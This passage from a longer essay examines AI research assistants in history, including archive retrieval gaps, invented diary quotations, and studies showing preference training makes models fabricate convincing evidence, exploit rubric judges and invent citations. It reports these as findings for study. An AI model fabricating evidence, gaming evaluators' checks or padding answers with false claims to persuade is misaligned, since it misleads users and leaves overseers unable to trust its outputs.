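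According to Finn and Khosrowi, an assistant that goes from a handful of passages to a finished paragraph hides most of the work of history. A historian reads widely, sometimes finds things by accident, and chooses sources for reasons that others can question. She asks who made each document and what they wanted from it, and compares her conclusions with those of other historians. Finn and Khosrowi fear that users will come to think of an archive as a complete and tidy record, and of history as something they can simply extract from it. They are not hostile to AI in general, and argue in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* that the output of generative AI can itself count as a kind of evidence.

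The Aldercombe riot shows how an answer can mislead even when all its citations are correct. Suppose the county record office had an assistant like Archibot and somebody asked it why the riot broke out. Thomas Pike's examination mentions the riot, so it would rank near the top, along with anything else the magistrate wrote down. The overseers' accounts could be used to test Pike's story, but they consist of names and shillings and never mention a riot, so they would probably rank too low to be among the final eight. The assistant would report that the rioters blamed the loss of relief, an explanation based entirely on what people under arrest had told a magistrate.

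The accounts might not be in the system. Someone had to keep them for two and a half centuries, an archivist had to decide they were worth collecting, and someone had to pay to scan them. In the Parliament's case, Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* advertises over 2.1 million documents, but Finn and Khosrowi cite a 2024 report that Archibot drew on 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million, or 5%. If ten files in the archive were relevant to a question and the 5% were a random sample, the chance that the assistant had none of the ten would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The real selection was not random, so the chance would be lower for some subjects and higher for others, and a user cannot tell which from the answer.

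Retrieval can also give a distorted picture of the documents an archive does contain. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) tested retrieval on 102,189 articles published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979. A search that used the vocabulary of the 1970s returned nothing from the 1950s. An answer about thirty years of debate could therefore rest entirely on the later articles and still look well sourced. The system's similarity scores were also only weakly related to a judge model's relevance ratings (a correlation of 0.275, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

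Better design can fix much of this. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann reserve a quota of sources for each period and make the historian approve the selection before a model analyses it. Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that plans several searches for each question. In a test on French politics in 1887, its first ten results included about 86% of the relevant documents. A system like that might search for the overseers' accounts, but it could not retrieve them if nobody had scanned them.

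### A diary that is not online

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, tried asking about a source of this kind. His students read an extract from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl, whom he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, Sand translated the extract himself, and neither version is online. In August 1944 Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside, where she read a newspaper report about civilians who had killed themselves at the end of the battle of Saipan. She wrote that she wanted to be no weaker than the women who had died.

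In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) reports asking three AI systems what Setsuko had written about Saipan in her diary. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no public record of such a diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini wrongly described Setsuko as a typist on the island and gave her diary an opening line that comes from an unidentified soldier's diary, much quoted online. It also described her pride and sense of duty giving way to disillusionment.

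Sand thinks what the models invented matters more than the fact that they invented it. Most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the models put Setsuko in the battle. Gemini's version ended in disillusionment, as modern readers expect of a war diary. The real Setsuko never went to Saipan, and what she read about it made her more patriotic. Sand uses the diary to teach students to ask how people in the past knew what they knew, and the invented version lacks everything that makes the real one useful for that. He calls this the lowest common denominator problem.

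He also suspects that invention is fundamental to how chatbots work. His own test gives some reason to doubt this, because one of the three chatbots invented nothing. In the sketchbook case, GPT-6.2 Astra identified a diary it could not read and left Humphries to obtain it. The flattening may be harder to fix. Even a completely accurate summary of what Japanese civilians wrote about Saipan could leave out Setsuko, because she was unusual and hardly anyone has read her.

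### History as a craft

Hitchcock (2026), in *History is a human craft*, goes further and argues that historians should usually refuse AI's help even if it is good. He says that writing history means deciding what matters, which no formula can do. He compares it to carving, where nobody can say which stroke of the knife turned the wood into a figure. Historians do much of their thinking while they write, so he believes that handing over the writing means handing over that thinking too. He also worries that the choices would then fall to companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which have commercial interests in the past and would have a growing influence on how people see it.

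In *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025), the digital historian Jason Heppler describes what might be lost when AI replaces the reading behind an essay. As a student, he planned to write his dissertation on the American Indian Movement, but a professor had him write an essay on how historians had treated the economy of the modern American West. The reading changed his mind, and he ended up writing a book about Silicon Valley. In 2025 he asked Claude for a similar essay and got a reasonable one in about eight minutes. He considers such essays useless to someone in his position, because he would not have read the books that led him to change his mind.

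### Which complaints would survive an error-free answer

A model that never made a false statement and cited only documents that supported its claims would avoid the wrong author, the denial about Goebbels and the invented diary. Waddington doubts that models will get there. She argues that the failures she found "are not bugs awaiting a patch", because they recur in systems from different companies and countries. But that shows only that the systems have something in common. Models from different companies also used to invent references, and Blevins found no invented references in his 2025 test. The forest management test is better evidence for her, since the omission persisted when the model changed, but it is a single question. Her account of the *Giftpilz* sessions does not say when they took place or which version of ChatGPT she used, so it is a poor guide to how often current models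 make such mistakes.

Some omission would remain, because an answer of a few hundred words leaves out nearly everything. The model could at least describe its sources and their gaps, as Finn and Khosrowi note that archive assistants sometimes do. They suggest telling users how many documents an answer draws on and calling the answer a "document synthesis". That would be easy to do and would probably help a careful reader, though it would not show what the missing documents contained.

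Hitchcock's objection doesn't depend on errors, so it would still stand without them, but it also doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular account is right. It would apply equally to a historian who hired an excellent ghostwriter. Hitchcock also says that models can never, "by definition", deal with the complexity of historical choice, but we could only establish that by comparing their interpretations with those of historians. The underlying disagreement is about whether we value history for what it tells us or for what people learn by doing it. Two historians could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about that. The answer may also depend on the reader, since a student needs the practice and someone who only wants to know who wrote *Der Giftpilz* does not.

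### Whether human surveys share the fault

Newcomers can't see what is missing from a human historian's survey either. For example, readers of the leading histories of food riots had little way of knowing about the farm labourers until Griffin wrote about them. Campbell observes that popular history books openly repackage existing knowledge in readable prose, and that the public is happy to call their authors historians.

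Critics of AI make such mistakes too. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), an article by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, complains that Claude failed a simple question about the first president of the European Commission when the Parliament tested it for Archibot. The next sentence says that Claude named "Robert Schuman 7" as the first president of the European Parliament, a different office. Schuman never led the Commission, but in 1958 he became the first president of the European Parliamentary Assembly, as the Parliament was then called. If the question was about the Parliament, Claude named the right man but added a stray number. The article doesn't mention the discrepancy, and only a reader who already knew about Schuman would notice it.

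None of these critics measures how often human surveys contain errors, so their evidence cannot show that models are worse. Finn and Khosrowi do say that archive assistants are, for now, more prone to error than human experts, but that comparison will need updating as the models improve.

A stronger reason to treat the two differently is that every reader of a printed survey gets the same text. If a specialist finds a mistake in it, she can warn other readers in a review, and the author can correct the next edition. Readers can also learn what an author tends to leave out. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. When Waddington returned to her question in a later session, the answer no longer included even the correct reference to Goebbels's diary.

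## The view that training against human judgement rewards plausibility

The errors that Waddington and Sand collected all looked like scholarship. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think that training explains this. Companies train models partly on human approval, and people approve of answers that look right. If a rater can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, training rewards both. On this view, optimisation predictably makes answers look more insightful than they are, and this gap may widen as models improve.

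### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Once a model can predict text, developers train it to imitate examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

1. Raters compare answers. A rater might read two explanations of the Aldercombe riot and pick the better one.
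2. Developers train a reward model, usually a second language model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score $r$. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so a lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

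Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the score matches the raters' judgements and those judgements are accurate. A rater with five minutes can't visit the county record office, so an invented examination of the labourer Thomas Pike may score as well as a real one, or better if the invented testimony is more quotable.

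### The curve that turns down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures what happens as the selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then select answers by a small model's score and check how the gold model scored them.

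They tracked how far selection had moved the answers from those of the starting model, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ. For best-of-n selection it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

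where $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it later bends down. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held for up to 60,000.

The values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ are invented, but they show the shape.

| Number of candidates | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.998 |
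| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, or about 147 candidates, but the small reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$. Going from that peak to 60,000 candidates would therefore raise the score by more than half while the true reward fell by a third.

The pure noise in the earlier best-of-100 calculation could never make the curve turn down. The paper attributes the downturn mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since strong selection favours answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

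With these values, a historian who keeps the best of ten drafts is well short of the peak, and even keeping the best of a thousand loses only 5%. The danger is greater in training, because reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can move it much further from where it started. In the experiments, the gold reward under reinforcement learning also rose and then fell, but it followed a different curve and peaked higher.

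The experiment also treats the gold model's verdicts as the truth, so the curve describes how a reward model diverges from its raters. It leaves out any additional gap between what the raters believe and what happened in 1766, which is the part that matters most for history.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers usually try to limit the damage by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward score, in proportion to how far the model has diverged from the starting model. This should keep its answers within the range that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

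Suppose a starting model's answers have an average score of 2, and the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. Suppose training makes the model produce such answers one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves its behavior unchanged. Its average score rises to about 22, but its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If those huge scores are all error, because the reward model scores invented documents far too highly, the answers are on average no better than before. Rarer and larger errors would raise the average further, without limit, for an even smaller penalty.

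Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty makes the answers better, without limit if quality itself has none. Their evidence suggests that the tails are light. When they used one reward model to score 16,000 answers from a chatbot, the scores roughly followed a bell curve, and a deliberate search for text with extremely high scores found little. But they think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption. If the reward has an upper limit, the catastrophic case cannot occur, whatever the distribution of errors.

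### Three minutes to judge a passage

Reward models are easy to fool in ways that people would notice at once, so Wen and colleagues tested people. In their reading task, each passage ran to about 5,000 tokens, well over 3,000 words, and came with a question and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to judge the model's answer using the passage and the model's argument, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

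A reviewer judging forty historical claims is in much the same position. The study also included a programming task, in which evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
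| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Preference training barely changed how often the model was right. But in the first reading setup, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The model fabricated evidence before and after the training. Before training, the fabrications were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently, selected passages that suited its answer and fabricated more convincing evidence. In a case about open-access publishing, the evaluator agreed with the model because the "statement and statistics" supported its answer, but Wen and colleagues classify those statistics as fabricated.

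In the programming task, evaluators mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests of their own, and after training, the model's faulty programs could pass all of them. Similarly, if reviewers of historical work checked only the first footnote, training on their verdicts would presumably improve that footnote but not necessarily the others.

Rewarding the model for being correct made it more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often, so training as such did not cause the problem. There is also no sign that the model intended to mislead. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on this one.

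The results come from one small, old model in each task, and nobody knows how far they apply to current models. The evaluators always worked under time pressure, and the study did not compare more skilled evaluators with less skilled ones. It shows that ordinary preference training can make wrong answers more convincing to careful people, but not how often this happens in the products historians use.

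### More claims, fewer of them accurate

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), looked at what happens when the reward is persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and recorded their opinions before and after. They then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

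In one experiment, the team trained a reward model to predict changes in opinion and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Accuracy fell even though selecting the best of 12 is mild optimization, with a $d$ of about 1.25. This doesn't contradict the earlier curve, because the reward model wasn't meant to measure accuracy.

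The choice of instructions had a larger effect. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy did, including storytelling and moral appeals. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

The false claims were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. Models persuaded people by making more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Each conversation in those conditions therefore contained between six and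 seven inaccurate claims, instead of about one.

A historical argument packed with names, dates and archive references may persuade for the same reason, and a reader would have more to check. But forming a view on a political issue is different from judging evidence about the past, and Hackenburg and colleagues set out to maximise persuasion, which companies that sell research tools presumably do not. Another of their results counts against this view. When they had open models imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion hardly changed.

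### Training against a rubric

A vague preference for one long report over another reveals little about what is wrong with either. Many developers now train research models against rubrics instead, which are lists of criteria that a model judge scores one by one. A rubric for a report on the Aldercombe riot might award points for citing the overseers' accounts, dating the cut in relief and discussing hunger as a rival explanation.

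In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model this way to search the web and write long, cited reports. The judge scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the report's overall score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. A model could learn to exploit a fixed list of criteria, so the system compares several reports during training and writes new criteria, some of them negative. For example, if the model starts copying web pages word for word to make its citations look precise, a new criterion can penalise that. This training raised the model's results on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points. Those benchmarks also use rubrics, so the gains show that the model learned to satisfy other people's rubrics as well as the ones it was trained on.

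The reward can also include appearance directly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases half of its reward on the rubric, a fifth on format, a fifth on citation quality, and a tenth on the use of search tools.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether higher rubric scores mean better answers. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned points on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge had often given credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or for something the answer never stated.

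Training with the strong judge still left a problem that better marking could not fix. When the three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

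The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or getting facts right. A historian could list the sources that a good account of the riot should cite, but not every false claim that an account might contain. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and their final judges were also models, which may share blind spots.

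The best evidence for rubrics comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Machine learning specialists preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. Early training runs had produced much longer plans, so the team imposed a strict length limit. For every rubric item, the judge also had to check the plan for general faults, such as vagueness or overlooked flaws.

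Those two precautions may explain why the results look so much better than Mahmoud's, though nobody has compared the two methods directly. The task also differs, because a plan makes few claims about the past. The specialists judged the plans by reading them, and nobody carried out the research to see which plans worked.

Finished research reports can also rate well for quality without being well supported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) rated the reports of nine systems for overall quality and separately checked their statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5's research system came second for quality, but only 60.72% of its statements were confirmed as correct, one of the lowest shares. About 11% were wrong, and the checker could not decide on most of the rest. The systems date from 2025, so the percentages are surely out of date. But a reward based on overall quality would have favoured that system over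 several whose statements were better supported. *ReportLogic* (2026) finds that ordinary model judges of such reports remain vulnerable to superficial cues.

### Better raters

Historians with archives and more than three minutes would certainly catch errors that Wen's evaluators missed, so an obvious reply is that companies could hire them. At the scale of training, this would be enormously expensive, because a reward model needs thousands of comparisons and testing the inference about Aldercombe alone could take weeks.

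More time alone may not be enough. In Wen's first reading setup, the reward model had learned from people who worked without a time limit, and wrong answers still became more convincing. Raters' preferences may also be quite weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and the people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed rating data in which identical content received scores across the entire scale. A specialist who rejects an account because the overseers' books contradict it has a firmer reason for the choice and would probably notice a swap.

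Other remedies change the scoring instead of the raters. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several, including combining reward models, randomly dropping criteria so that a model never trains twice on the same rubric, and repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. These remedies make a proxy harder to exploit, but they don't give the judge any new evidence.

### Rewards for citations that someone has checked

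Citations are a natural place to add such evidence, but rewarding them without checking them could easily backfire. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether it already has. The experiment put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some with only their initial training and others with further training. In the versions with further training, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misused reference from 34% to 74%. In the others, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, partly because they seldom cited anything.

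Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards caused this is "possibly, but not proven", and even that may overstate the support for the theory. The models may have just been following instructions. Fabrication rose most steeply during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and then levelled off. The predicted concentration on obscure but real sources did not appear. The study also included no leading commercial models.

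Training can also reward only citations that hold up. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) breaks a difficult question into simple statements. The model gets credit for a statement if its answer names the people or things involved, the cited web pages support the statement, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. The system checks at most 20 cited pages per answer, so a model can't raise its score by citing hundreds. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the larger of two models scored 24.8% after this training, against 18.9% after training that rewarded only correct answers.

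This method would suit the sketchbook at Yale. A model would have to show that its candidate left Montreal at the right time and fitted the dates on the drawings, and cite a supporting page for each step. But the reward also depends on an answer key, because a wrong final answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. There is no such key for why the crowd gathered at Aldercombe. Checking citations could still catch invented and misreported documents, but a model trained this way might then make its remaining errors in what it infers from the documents.

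### Whether the gap grows

There is less evidence that the gap will widen than that it exists. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared only two sizes of language model, and the larger, five times the size of the smaller, exploited the reward model no more. Using larger reward models, or training them on more comparisons, reduced the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found almost the same growth in undeserved points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the persuasion study, larger open models were more accurate when all had the same further training.

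One comparison from that study does fit the prediction. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from the previous August, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so their later training probably explains the differences, but OpenAI has not described it in enough detail for others to identify the cause.

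Together, these results suggest that a model's size matters less than whether its judges can assess its work accurately. Software makes this possible in mathematics and programming, and developers now train heavily on such tasks. The cryptic but reliable answers that Humphries got from GPT-6.2 Astra do not look much like the product of a system trained to please readers. Perhaps habits learned from checkable problems carry over to history. If they do, a theory based on training for human approval will describe new models less and less well.

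No published study appears to have tested whether preference training makes false historical claims more convincing. The nearest work on history, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), scores models against rubrics but does not examine how training shaped their performance. The rise of about 24 points in wrong answers accepted on the reading task can't be assumed to hold for history. Historians know far more about their subject than Wen's evaluators knew about the passages, which should make them harder to fool. But those evaluators had the evidence on screen, while a historian checking a claim about the Aldercombe overseers would have to consult their accounts in a record office.

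## Whether expert ratings of novelty track good research

The three views disagree about what models can do, but all rely on experts, either to check a model's answers or to train it better. An expert who consults the documents can often find out whether a claim holds. But supervisors, funders and editors regularly have to choose between ideas before anyone has consulted the documents, from only a few pages of description. It is much less clear that experts can recognise insight at that stage.

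Nearly all the evidence comes from the sciences, and the best of it comes from research on language models. That field is convenient to study because researchers can test an idea in a few weeks.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere to write one idea each about prompting, or finding better ways to word instructions to a model. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. The team used the top-ranked ideas and a second set that one member picked by hand. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the human ideas from the AI ones. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came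 from.

On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.81 for novelty. AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), though chance could explain the difference in feasibility.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary human ideas with the best of thousands generated by the model. A historian asked for a thesis within ten days might also submit an ordinary one.

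The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). In history, feasibility largely means whether the records survive and contain the evidence the thesis needs. A panel that scored proposals the same way could approve a study of the Aldercombe overseers whose accounts had burned in 1820.

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea within their preferred topics. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. A new group of 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the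 ideas came from, read the papers and the code. The table compares their scores with the scores the same ideas received as proposals.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
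| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas led on all four scores as proposals, but each score fell significantly further than it did for the human ideas, leaving the AI ideas behind on all four once the projects were finished. That final deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but does not establish that the human ideas were better.

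A difference in effort doesn't explain the fall very well. People with AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113 for the other group), but the reviewers thought both groups had followed their instructions about equally faithfully and written equally good code.

Part of the fall may be due to which ideas people happened to carry out. The 24 AI ideas they carried out averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two sets of AI ideas in the earlier study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, a little below their full group's 5.10. If early scores contain a lot of noise, a group that starts unusually high will tend to drop back. If we measure from the full groups' averages instead, AI ideas lost about 1.4 points and human ideas about 0.3, so the gap between the two falls shrinks from 1.83 to roughly 1.1, which is still large.

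The drop in novelty ratings is the oddest result, because carrying out an idea does not change whether somebody had it before. Reviewers may have recognised familiar work more easily once they saw the method in use. They also spent longer on each review, 52 minutes instead of 32. Or disappointing results may have made the idea itself seem less original. A historian who reads a dull article about food riots might likewise rate its thesis as less original than it had seemed in outline.

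For choosing between proposals, the correlations matter more than the averages. An idea's score before the work barely predicted its score afterwards. Across the four scores and two groups, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and the lowest was for excitement about AI ideas. These results give no sign that the reviewers could tell which ideas would turn out best, but with so few projects, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, and noise in the ratings would make any real correlation look weaker.

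Si and colleagues' examples suggest why. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and one who didn't wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". One AI proposal relied on data that did not exist. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information it needed. Reviewers had also been excited that this second proposal promised ratings from native speakers, but the researcher used a model judge instead to save time and money. Historians who work in archives would recognize these problems. A proposal may cite a series of parish accounts that is missing, or that survives but never mentions the people in question.

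All the projects concerned prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can propose. The finding that reviewers had difficulty predicting results is less likely to be out of date, since improvements in models don't by themselves make people better at predicting.

### Looking for a source instead of rating novelty

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research had copied its ideas and to look for the originals. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals made with the Stanford team's software, four examples that the team had published, and ten papers from another system. Whenever an expert reported serious copying, Gupta and Pruthi asked the supposed source's authors whether they agreed.

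The source authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. In seven of these, the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and in five it combined large parts of two or three. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached. Two of the four examples from the Stanford study were among the confirmed cases.

One of those two proposals was to measure how certain a model is by generating several answers, comparing every pair, and treating the answers as a network. A 2023 paper had already done this, using the term "weighted adjacency matrix" where the proposal used "resonance graph". The Stanford reviewers had not spotted the match.

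Rating novelty is a different task from searching for a source. A reviewer who can't remember anything similar tends to give a high novelty score, so unfamiliar vocabulary and gaps in the reviewer's reading both help a proposal. Someone searching for a source has to work out the idea behind the vocabulary and then find a particular paper. If they find it, other people can compare the two texts. The Stanford reviewers could search too, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier work, but nobody had told them to keep looking until they found a match.

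This carries over easily to history. Suppose a model proposes that the crowds of 1766 engaged in "informal contract enforcement with local elites". A reader might find that novel, although it is close to Bohstedt's argument that riots worked like negotiation. A specialist asked who had said it before, rather than how novel it was, would probably think of Bohstedt within a minute.

Searching for a copied source would be harder in history. Gupta and Pruthi had a model write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested whether software could catch them. Two models recognised the copying about 89% of the time when they were given the original, but only 51% and 69% of the time when they had to find it through a search engine for academic papers. Such a search engine may not cover the books, local journals and unpublished theses that contain a lot of historical scholarship, and the museum researchers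 who had already identified Chabot had published nothing.

The 24% may be too high. People told to presume copying will see more of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the expert's score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The source authors may also see their own ideas too readily in other people's work. More importantly, the study had no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers often reinvent old ideas, and nobody knows whether the model did so more often than they do.

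### The same expert three weeks later

Individual experts are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues had researchers rate one unchanged idea twice and found that a person's score had to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. Ratings of originality were about as stable as the overall score, but ratings of clarity were much less stable.

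Zhang and colleagues call this drift, which suggests a general movement in one direction. The average score rose, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.12 to 1.01 points, so there may have been no general movement, only a lot of individual inconsistency. The researchers gave about the same weight to originality, clarity and practicality both times.

A shift in reviewers' standards would not explain the Stanford result, because it should have affected human and AI ideas alike. The human ideas served as a rough control, and three of their four scores barely changed. The fourth, their overall score, fell by 0.63, perhaps because people judge a finished paper more harshly than a plan.

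Zhang's researchers also rated the human idea well above the AI ideas both times, the opposite of the Stanford result. This is probably because Zhang's team took its human ideas from recent published papers that others had cited, whereas most of the Stanford writers had invented theirs for the study. The result of such a study depends heavily on which human ideas the organisers choose. If they compared a model's ideas with Thompson's best article, we would learn little about how the model compares with a typical doctoral student.

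### Model judges

If experts are slow, expensive and inconsistent, one alternative is to have a model judge novelty. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took research questions from scientists' own recent preprints, had 26 models propose hypotheses, and asked each scientist to rate five of them. After excluding careless answers, they had 25,139 sets of ratings.

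Model judges' scores for novelty, feasibility and the probability that a hypothesis was true each correlated with the scientists' scores at 0.35 at most. The judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. All the standard methods did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. These included measures of unusual wording and of distance in meaning from earlier text.

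The model judges also preferred other models' hypotheses to the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty rating of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36, while DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the experts' ratings, but the scientists did not rate their own hypotheses for comparison.

A model trained on the scientists' preferences did better, correctly predicting their judgements of novelty 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agree about 61% of the time, though that is a different task. But the model learned to predict how a hypothesis strikes an expert. If the Stanford result holds more widely, these impressions only weakly predict how the research will turn out, and selecting hard for them would repeat the mistake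 of the best-of-100 calculation with a cheaper rater.

The experts' tastes would be a problem too. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was probably true than whether it was new. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, though they did not rate them lower. All the participants knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may explain some of these preferences.

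The fields did not include history. Social science is the nearest, and AI hypotheses received their lowest ratings there, though by small margins. Bao and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that models do poorly where scholars hold competing interpretations. That would also apply to history.

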